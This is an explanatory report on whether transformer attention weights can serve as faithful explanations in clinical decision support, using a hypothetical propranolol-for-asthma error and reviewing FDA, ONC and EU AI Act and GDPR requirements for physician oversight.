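# Attention-based explanations in clinical decision support: requirements for physician oversight and error detection

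## Decision support, transformers and attention weights

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance document for manufacturers and agency staff, lists alerts, reminders, order sets, patient summaries and diagnostic support as examples. The FDA regulates some of this software as a medical device. Much clinical decision support software runs on rules that people wrote. In one of the FDA's examples, a program notifies a clinician that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker. Anyone who wants to know why the warning appeared can look up the rule.

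Other systems learn from past records. Many use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a patient's history and produces a recommendation for that patient, which may be a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a proposed treatment. Nobody wrote the rule that links the history to the output, so a physician cannot look it up. According to *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), many of the models that predict best give little insight into how individual medical events contribute to a prediction.

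Transformers compute attention weights, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how much one position in the input draws on another. A developer can turn them into highlights, a display that marks or ranks items in the patient's record for the physician. The highlights are meant to show what drove a recommendation so that the physician can tell when it is wrong.

### A patient with tremor and asthma

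A hypothetical patient's record contains four findings, where a finding is one clinically meaningful item such as a symptom, lab result, diagnosis or drug. The findings are essential tremor (involuntary, rhythmic shaking, usually of the arms), a heart rate of 92 beats a minute, raised blood pressure, and an asthma diagnosis from many years ago. The system recommends propranolol.

Three of the four findings fit that choice. The clinical review *Managing Essential Tremor* places propranolol among the drugs of first choice for the condition. The drug's label, PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals' *Propranolol Hydrochloride Tablets, USP Rx* (2025), also lists high blood pressure as a use. It excludes patients whose hearts beat too slowly, but 92 beats a minute is not too slow. The fourth finding rules the drug out, because the label lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication. Propranolol is non-selective,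 meaning that it blocks beta-receptors in the airways as well as in the heart. Stimulating those receptors widens the airways, so blocking them can bring on an asthma attack.

The recommendation is therefore wrong. Most physicians would recognize this if they knew about the asthma, but they may not notice it in a real record.

### From record to tokens

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens. In written notes, a token is typically a piece of a word; in structured records, it is a diagnosis code, a drug code, a lab value or part of one of these. The choices made in converting a record into tokens determine which parts of the record can later be highlighted.

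*ASCENDgpt* (2025), a model of cardiovascular risk, illustrates one way to turn a patient record into tokens. Its example is a 45-year-old man with an outpatient visit, a diagnosis of hypertension, a high creatinine result and a prescription. Each event becomes a short run of tokens for its type, its content, the setting, the day and the patient's age, with markers between events. The creatinine result takes seven tokens, and the four events, with the patient's sex and the markers, take 28. Numbers usually lose their exact values in this conversion. *Chronic Kidney Disease Prognosis Prediction Using Transformer* (2025) sorts the values of each type of lab measurement into ten equal-sized groups and keeps only the group. Under such a scheme, a heart rate of 92 might become "heart rate, eighth group", and a display built on the tokens would show 92 and 94 identically.

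Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared some of these choices in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*. They trained one transformer design eight times on records from a children's hospital in Toronto, each time with a different way of making tokens, and compared the results on 74 prediction tasks. Fusing a code and its value into a single token performed better than splitting them on 73 of the tasks and required 39.5% less computation to train. When the two are split, the model has to learn that "eighth group" means one thing after heart rate and another after potassium.

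That accuracy result also matters for explanation. A lab result has one attention weight with fused tokens but two or more with split tokens, and a physician can't interpret a weight on "eighth group" until the software links it to the heart rate. Some of the versions that Guo and colleagues trained also recorded a lab test as three events (the order, the specimen collection and the result), which divides one finding among even more tokens.

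Real records are also very long. In the data behind *EHR-MPC* (2026), a system for planning sepsis treatment, the median patient's record has 20,232 tokens, about nine in ten of which are vital signs or lab results. An old asthma diagnosis could be a single token in a record of that size.

### One attention step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, originally for machine translation. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. It then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to obtain three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The query and the keys determine how strongly one position draws on the others. The value is the content that a position passes on. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices Q, K and V gives the formula

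$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of each query and key.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the patient's four findings is one token, and look at the position from which the model reads off its recommendation (often a marker at the start of the sequence, or else the last token). The model takes the dot product of that position's query with each finding's key: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A larger dot product means a better match. It divides each by √d, which is 8 when d is 64, the size that Vaswani and colleagues used. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

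$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

| Finding | Dot product | Score s | e to the power s | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential tremor | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 |
| Heart rate 92 | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Raised blood pressure | 4 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
| Asthma (old diagnosis) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Dividing by √d keeps the softmax weights from becoming too lopsided. If the numbers in a query and a key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors tend to produce larger dot products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large values push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights. The example is consistent with this, since without the division tremor would take more than 0.999 of the weight and the other three findings would share the remainder.

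The softmax never returns exactly zero, so the asthma gets a weight of 0.08 even though its key does not match the query at all. The weights also always sum to 1, so adding a fifth finding with a score of 2 lowers the asthma's weight from 0.08 to 0.05, even though the asthma's own score has not changed. For the same reason, the average weight in a record of 20,232 tokens is about 0.00005.

The last part of the formula multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up:

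$$\text{output}=0.58\,v_{\text{tremor}}+0.21\,v_{\text{heart rate}}+0.13\,v_{\text{pressure}}+0.08\,v_{\text{asthma}}$$

A finding's contribution to the output depends on both its attention weight, which is a single number, and its value vector, which can be large or small and point in any direction.

The attention computation described above is one head in one layer. Each head has its own learned matrices, and a layer runs several heads side by side so that different heads can pick up different relations in the same record. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each layer. The model that Guo and colleagues trained has 12 heads in each of 28 layers, 336 in all, and each head produces its own set of weights for the same patient. After the heads, every layer passes each position through a small feed-forward network, which works on that position alone and has no attention weights.

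Attention weights are harder to interpret from the second layer on, because the vector at the asthma position no longer stands for asthma alone. It already includes content from other positions, and their vectors may include content from it. Some designs also restrict which positions can draw on each other. Guo and colleagues limit each position to a window of 128 tokens in two out of three layers. In those layers, the last position cannot give any direct weight to a diagnosis thousands of tokens back, however important it is. Several methods combine the weights across heads and layers into one score per token, but their results do not always agree.

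### Why the weights look like reasons

People understandably read attention weights as reasons. Each input item has a weight, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1, so they look like percentages of responsibility. "58% tremor, 21% heart rate" sounds like a colleague explaining a prescription. The weights are also part of the computation that produced the recommendation, whereas many other explanation methods probe the model from outside and approximate it.

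Attention is also attractive because it requires less computation than some outside methods. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) found two widely used outside methods, KernelSHAP and LIME, computationally infeasible for clinical predictions over time, and judged attention an efficient and effective tool when developers use it properly. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they showed attention heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence.

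None of this establishes that an attention weight is a reason for a model's output, and researchers disagree about whether it is, as *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) recounts. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) take what seems the right starting position in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language-processing models. They argue that any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified, and that attention should face the same tests as any other method.

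### What an explanation is for

The tests that matter for an explanation depend on its purpose. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that engineers mostly want to understand a model's inner workings, for instance to debug it, while clinicians care about the clinical relevance of its output. For a physician reviewing a recommendation, that interest covers two separate tasks.

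One use of the highlights is to check the model's reasoning. The physician assumes they show what the model used and asks whether it was a good basis for the recommendation. For example, a physician would accept tremor as a reason for propranolol, but not the name of the ward. The check is worthless if the model used something other than what was highlighted.

The other is to expose a wrong recommendation, which succeeds if the physician rejects the propranolol. A display can do this without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would do better with it because the odd highlights would make them doubt the incorrect outputs, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its output. Conversely, a perfectly accurate display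 with tremor at the top might reassure the physician, because tremor is a valid reason to give propranolol.

Developers, unlike physicians, use explanations to find faults in the model, and they can examine thousands of cases without the time pressure of treating a patient. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of variables that nobody had screened beforehand. One strong predictor of imminent death was a visit from a priest. If the pattern of religious visits changed, the predictions could go wrong even though the patients were just as ill as before. The paper also cites models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays that relied on features such as the letter "R" beside the right side of the image. These are examples of shortcuts, patterns that predict the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the patient's disease.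 A physician may dismiss a single odd highlight, but a developer who sees it in one patient in ten can recognize it as a fault that needs repair.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and automation bias

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep the two strictly separate. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on reasoning the model did not use. The same would hold for a physician given such an explanation for a clinical prediction.

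Asking physicians whether the highlights look right therefore measures only plausibility. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be faithful for every input, and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of case.

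*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) divides explanations of biomedical models into evidence, which is information from the model, and the interpretation people give it. For the propranolol patient, the weight of 0.58 is evidence. "The system chose propranolol because of the tremor" is an interpretation, and it can be false even though the number is correct.

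Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them to, and notes that the bias grows when a decision is urgent. The term comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that also describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' correct ratings of mammograms from 82.3% to 45.5%. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* warns that the bias may also lead clinicians to reverse their own correct decisions.

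Signing the propranolol order for the tremor patient would be an error of commission. Highlights can also lead to an error of omission. A physician who might otherwise have read through the old diagnoses sees a ranked list, finds sensible items at the top, and stops before reaching the asthma at the bottom.

The model may have used the patient's asthma even though its attention weight is only 0.08, so a more careful physician who reads to the end of the list could be wrong to conclude that the model did not use it. The asthma's value vector may be so large that even this small weight moved the output well away from propranolol, though not far enough to change the recommendation. Another head may have given the asthma most of its weight. Or an earlier layer may already have carried information about the asthma into the position for tremor, where it now counts towards the 0.58. The patient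 should not get propranolol in any of these cases, but a developer would have a different fault to repair in each.

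## What US and EU rules require of the explanation

Under both US and EU law, physicians should be able to question a recommendation. In the United States, software that lets them review the basis of its recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. In the European Union, the same software is normally regulated as a device anyway, and its manufacturer's duties include transparency. Neither US nor EU law mentions attention weights, so developers have to work out which legal requirements a display of highlights could meet.

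### The US exclusion for reviewable decision support

Congress created the exclusion in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explains how it reads the section in its guidance of 29 January 2026. A software function falls outside the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (an instrument that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system such as ECG leads.
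2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

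A software function that fails a criterion is a device. The manufacturer can still sell it by meeting the FDA's device requirements, which for many products include clearance or approval before sale. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the statute in a different way than the FDA suggests.

A model that learns from whole records could fail Criterion 2, even though the criterion looks easy to meet. The FDA counts patient information as medical information when well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care. A tremor diagnosis qualifies, but visits from a priest, which one intensive care model used to predict death, probably would not. A developer who feeds every field of the record into a transformer may not know that the model uses such a field.

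The FDA interprets "recommendations" in Criterion 3 as options that inform a physician's judgment, such as a ranked list of treatments. A single, specific output does not qualify, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Since propranolol is one of several first-choice drugs for essential tremor, a system that recommended it alone would have a weaker case for avoiding the device rules than one that ranked it among alternatives.

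### Images, waveforms and urgent decisions

Criterion 1 concerns the kind of input data. A better explanation cannot make up for failing it, because the statute requires all four criteria. Software that analyzes a CT scan is a device, but software that works from the radiologist's written report of that scan may not be. The FDA similarly classifies a blood pressure of 120/80 or a potassium result from the lab as medical information, but an ECG waveform or the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

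The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, and many measurements in a hospital record fall between the two. Routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern. The agency's non-device examples also include software that interprets a hospitalized patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for IV fluids. But hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate readings do form a pattern, even if the software takes them from the patient's record. So do serial results over 24 hours for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

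This distinction matters for transformers because developers often train them on nearly everything in the record. Vital signs and lab results made up most of the sepsis data behind EHR-MPC, and a model that analyzed hourly readings of that kind would probably be a device. A developer who wants the exclusion must therefore decide before training which measurements to leave out, because it is too late to do so when designing the display.

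Urgent uses fail Criterion 4 because, the FDA reasons, a physician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device within the agency's oversight. Sepsis alarms are also devices, as is software that uses a radiologist's reported findings to decide whether a suspected stroke patient should go to a major stroke center. Highlights might help the physician who receives a sepsis alarm, but they would not change the alarm's legal status.

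### Criterion 4, item by item

The FDA recommends providing four kinds of information with software that meets the other criteria and supports decisions that are not time-critical. An attention display could provide some of the information for two of them.

| What the FDA recommends | What an attention display could supply | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| The product's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Nothing | A statement in the software or its labeling |
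| The required inputs, how to obtain them, their relevance and the data quality they need | Some of the inputs the model received for this patient | The full list of inputs, with instructions |
| A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and its validation | Nothing | A description of the model, its training data and its clinical studies |
| Relevant facts about this patient, with knowns and unknowns such as missing or corrupted values | The findings with the largest weights | A check of the record for missing, corrupted or unexpected values |

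The account of method, data and validation is the most demanding item. The FDA asks for a summary of the general approach and lists AI and machine learning among the acceptable ones, so the guidance does not rule out a transformer in principle. It also asks for a description of the data that lets physicians judge whether the patients in it resemble their own, and for study results that reveal any groups in which the algorithm is untested or performs unevenly. An attention weight describes one computation on one patient's record, so a physician in a rural clinic cannot learn from it that all the training data came from urban teaching hospitals.

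Attention is more useful for the patient-specific item. The FDA considers it helpful for a physician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of its examples, a tool lists treatments for end-stage renal disease and describes how the patient's data match the criteria in practice guidelines. A transformer has no written criteria to match, so the closest equivalent is a ranked list of findings. This is weaker than a guideline match because it shows the physician the fact but not the rule it triggered. Attention also can't supply the unknowns, such as kidney function that nobody measured, because there is usually no token for a missing result.

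The FDA comes closest to asking for an attribution in one of its examples of software that fails. The tool reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its labeling covers the purpose, users and patient population. The FDA still finds three faults: the tool does not adequately disclose which information it considers, it gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, and it gives the physician no way to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

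A developer could reasonably offer highlights as those key variables. The word "influenced" is a claim about cause, though. If the highlighted findings did not affect the output, the developer has not disclosed what the FDA asks for, however sensible the list looks. Yet the agency recommends no test of influence. It mentions usability testing, which some developers may need in order to evaluate whether their design meets Criterion 4, but a usability test reveals how physicians use a display and cannot establish that the display is faithful. (Whether physicians can in practice review the basis of a recommendation is an empirical question, which comes up later.)

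Much of Criterion 4 has nothing to do with attention, as another failing example shows. A tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies states its inputs clearly, but it fails because physicians cannot get the full study reports. It also does not identify the studies that best match the patient or give the warnings and contraindications from the drugs' labeling. A similar tool for chemotherapy that does supply these things passes. For the propranolol patient, printing the label's contraindications beside the recommendation would show the physician that asthma is one of them, whatever weight the model gave it.

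The FDA gives three full examples of software that meets Criterion 4: the kidney disease tool, the chemotherapy tool, and one that compares a lung patient's daily steps with those of similar people. It does not describe any of them as a neural network trained on patient records. Developers of such models can learn from the mammography example what level of explanation is inadequate, but they have no example of a model like theirs that meets the criterion.

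### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA replaced its September 2022 final guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction to the new version later that month. Under the 2022 version, software failed Criterion 3 if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or offered a single treatment. The FDA now extends enforcement discretion to some software of both kinds, such as the cardiovascular risk predictor and a tool that recommends one specific antibiotic. Many clinical transformers produce this kind of output, so some that failed under the 2022 version could now qualify for enforcement discretion.

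The agency now also treats urgency mainly under Criterion 4, as a limit on the physician's ability to review. In 2022 it counted time-critical use against software under Criterion 3, and the correction of 29 January removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of that criterion. The 2022 version called for a summary of the logic or methods behind a recommendation. The current version calls for a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and says the summary could include logic and methods.

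A new passage warns against information overload and advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first, with further detail available as appropriate. This favors short ranked lists, the usual form of highlights. A developer could also cite it to justify ending the list before the old asthma diagnosis.

The revision makes the explanation more important. As more predictive models avoid FDA review, the physician's own review becomes the main check on their recommendations. The FDA also now recommends somewhat less detail about the logic behind those recommendations.

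### Generative AI and the dispute over responsibility

The January guidance does not settle how the FDA will treat devices built on generative AI, such as language models that write answers to open-ended questions. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market yet uses the technology in a regulated way. In August 2026 the agency asked for advice in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

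The FDA's discussion paper proposes assessing risk along two axes. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the first as the activity the software performs, from giving information to acting autonomously, and the second as the consequence of relying on an incorrect output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) places a health risk score at the informational end of the first axis and a system that prescribes medication at the autonomous end. Neither axis measures how well a physician can review the output, which is the only thing Criterion 4 covers.

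The FDA is also considering testing devices in a way modeled on how hospitals credential doctors. Examiners combine structured assessments of a physician's knowledge and reasoning with other evidence, rather than testing every case the physician might meet. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the equivalent for a device as benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market in return for strong monitoring afterwards. A regulator that took this approach would judge the system by its answers and rely less on an explanation of how it reached them.

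None of this is policy yet. Covington points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) observes that the paper mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote. A developer of decision support based on a language model still has to work from the January guidance.

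The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Business groups broadly liked the two axes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls them "a meaningful conceptual advance" in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks the FDA not to use the word "device" for software that falls outside the statutory definition. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules.

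Provider groups worry about what that oversight would make them answerable for. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strong for faults that show up only across many patients, because a physician sees one case at a time and has no access to the training data. It is weaker for faults that a single chart reveals, because a developer cannot examine the patient and the exclusion in section 520(o) assumes that the professional makes the decision after reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

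The FDA can settle only part of this because it regulates products and their manufacturers, while state courts decide malpractice and product liability claims. A physician who signed the propranolol order could face a negligence claim whatever the agency concludes about the software. The display might then become evidence. The developer could argue that the physician ignored the asthma if the display showed it prominently, but the patient's lawyer could criticize the developer's design if the display buried the asthma under plausible reasons for the drug.

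### Federal certification and source attributes

A separate federal program has required some transparency about predictive tools in electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and hospitals and clinicians need certified ones to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. The HTI-1 rule requires certified systems to support "source attributes", a standard set of facts about each decision support tool, sometimes called a model card.

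The regulation text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists 31 of these attributes for predictive tools. They include who funded the tool, whether it should inform or replace clinical management, which patients were in the training data, how the tool performed on outside data, and how often the developer checks its validity and fairness. Developers must also analyze the risks of each predictive tool they supply, considering its intelligibility among other characteristics. All of the attributes describe the tool in general, so a physician could not learn from them why it recommended propranolol for a particular patient.

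ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, will end these requirements on 28 December. It removes the source attributes, the duty to let users view and change them, and the risk management requirements, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified the proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Developers also told the agency that engagement among clinical users was low.

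The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician commenters objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. In the meantime, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their license and service agreements for this reason.

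The practical loss is smaller when a developer claims the FDA exclusion for its software. A developer who follows the FDA's recommendations on Criterion 4 still has to describe the intended users, the data and the validation studies, which provides much of the same information. The loss is greater for predictive tools that rely on neither the exclusion nor FDA clearance, such as one that forecasts missed appointments.

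### How the EU classifies the same software

EU law has no counterpart to the US exclusion. The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment, and a clear explanation does not exempt it. In *Snitem* (C-329/16), decided in 2017 under the previous directive, the EU Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA includes software that gives this kind of warning, such as the one about asthma and beta-blockers, among its examples of software that is not a device.

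Under Rule 11 of the Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions belongs in risk class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. For class IIa and above, a notified body (an independent organization that a member state designates) must assess the product before sale.

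The Regulation requires manufacturers to validate their software, evaluate it clinically, reduce the risk of use errors and supply instructions. The requirement to give reasons for individual outputs comes instead from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Under Article 6(1), an AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, as nearly all AI-based decision support does under Rule 11. The manufacturer must then comply with both laws but can combine the paperwork, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment.

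### Transparency and human oversight in the AI Act

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its manufacturer, to make the system transparent enough for deployers (professional users such as hospitals) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The FDA recommends providing much of the same information under Criterion 4.

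The same list requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This wording suggests that a system without such a capability may still be lawful if users can interpret and use its output appropriately in some other way. If a product displays highlights, its instructions should describe them and explain how to interpret them.

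Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

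The awareness requirement is modest, and a manufacturer might meet it on paper with a warning in the instructions that does not change how often physicians follow bad advice. The broader requirement of effective oversight is harder to meet with a warning. A manufacturer would struggle to present the highlights as an oversight measure if its own studies found that physicians accepted more wrong recommendations with them than without them.

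Article 14 also provides the best argument in the Act for requiring faithful explanations. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, and the article refers to the interpretation tools available to them. An attention display is one such tool. If a physician concludes from the display that the model ignored the asthma when another attention head had used it, the manufacturer's tool has led the physician to interpret the output incorrectly. However, this argument depends on the word "correctly". The Act does not define a faithful explanation or set a threshold for one.

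### What a patient can demand

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it will rarely apply to clinical decision support. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for healthcare services. It does not include ordinary software for diagnosis or prescribing, which is high-risk because it is a medical device, so the propranolol patient would have no claim under Article 86.

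Even where the right applies, it concerns the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might satisfy it by explaining that a nurse used the system's priority score together with the patient's symptoms. The hospital would not obviously have to explain how the model arrived at the score.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a fuller explanation of the system's logic but covers fewer decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because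 neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far a change in the data would have led to a different result could be sufficient. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

This ruling comes closer than any other US or EU text to requiring faithfulness, since an account of the principles *actually applied* cannot be merely plausible. Attention weights alone do not meet the Court's suggestion. A weight of 0.58 on tremor does not show whether the recommendation would change if tremor were absent. To find out, the developer has to change the input and run the model again.

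The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it normally doesn't apply when a physician reviews the recommendation, but the review has to be real. In an earlier credit case, C-634/21 (2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose physicians approve almost everything the system recommends.

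### Application dates and liability in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation and the GDPR already apply, but the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14 will therefore bind most clinical decision support from August 2028. Article 86 will have little effect before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk classification. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

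In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's annexes. The Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to them only through later measures under device law. A manufacturer planning for 2028 should monitor the proposal, since it would determine whether Articles 13 and 14 apply to its product.

The EU has moved some way towards the position on liability that American provider groups want. A new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove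 and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. National law still governs the physician's own liability, so a patient may have claims against both the manufacturer and the physician.

### Whether either system requires a faithful attribution

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a reviewable basis | Can take the software out of device regulation | None on device status |
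| What the physician must be able to do | Review the basis of the recommendation independently | Interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it |
| Content of the explanation for one patient | The FDA recommends relevant patient facts, missing data and key variables | The AI Act prescribes no fixed content |
| What the patient can demand | No right to an explanation under the FDA or ONC rules | An explanation of solely automated decisions now, and of some Annex III decisions later |
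| Time-critical uses | Always a device | A device like any other, with the same duties |

US rules are more specific than EU rules about what an explanation must contain, and they give developers a stronger incentive to provide a good one, because it can save them the cost of a device submission. But the EU requirements also apply to urgent and image-based systems, which cannot qualify for the US exclusion no matter how good their explanations are.

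Neither the US nor the EU requires an attribution for each input or sets a faithfulness test for developers who provide one. But an unfaithful display would not fit the language both use. The FDA refers to variables that "influenced" a recommendation, the AI Act to correct interpretation, and the Court to the principles actually applied. A developer who describes attention weights to a regulator in any of these terms is making a factual claim about the model, and should have evidence that removing or changing the highlighted findings alters the output.

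## Turning attention weights into a list of findings

A transformer computes far more attention weights than anyone can read. For a record of 20,232 tokens, the median length in the sepsis data behind EHR-MPC, a single head that can draw on the whole record computes about 409 million of them, and a model may have hundreds of heads. A physician has time for a handful of lines. To get from the weights to those lines, a developer has to make five choices:

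1. Which output to explain, and which position to read. For a recommendation, this is normally the position from which the model reads off its answer.
2. Which layers and heads to use.
3. How to combine them, and whether to include anything besides the weights.
4. How to merge the scores of separate tokens into findings.
5. How many findings to show.

Most of the research concerns how to combine the weights. The methods differ enough that the propranolol patient's asthma can rank anywhere from first to last for the same model and record.

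### Raw and averaged attention

The simplest method takes the last layer, looks at the read-off position r, and averages the weights that the H heads give to each token i:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(L)}_{h,r,i}$$

Here A is the table of attention weights and L is the number of the last layer. The model has already computed these weights, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation.

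Averaging treats every head as equally important, which can hide a specialized one. If one of 336 heads gives the asthma a weight of 0.90 and the others give it almost none, the average is about 0.003. Taking the largest weight across heads would put the asthma back on the list, but it would also add anything else that a single head weighted heavily, even if that head had no influence on the output.

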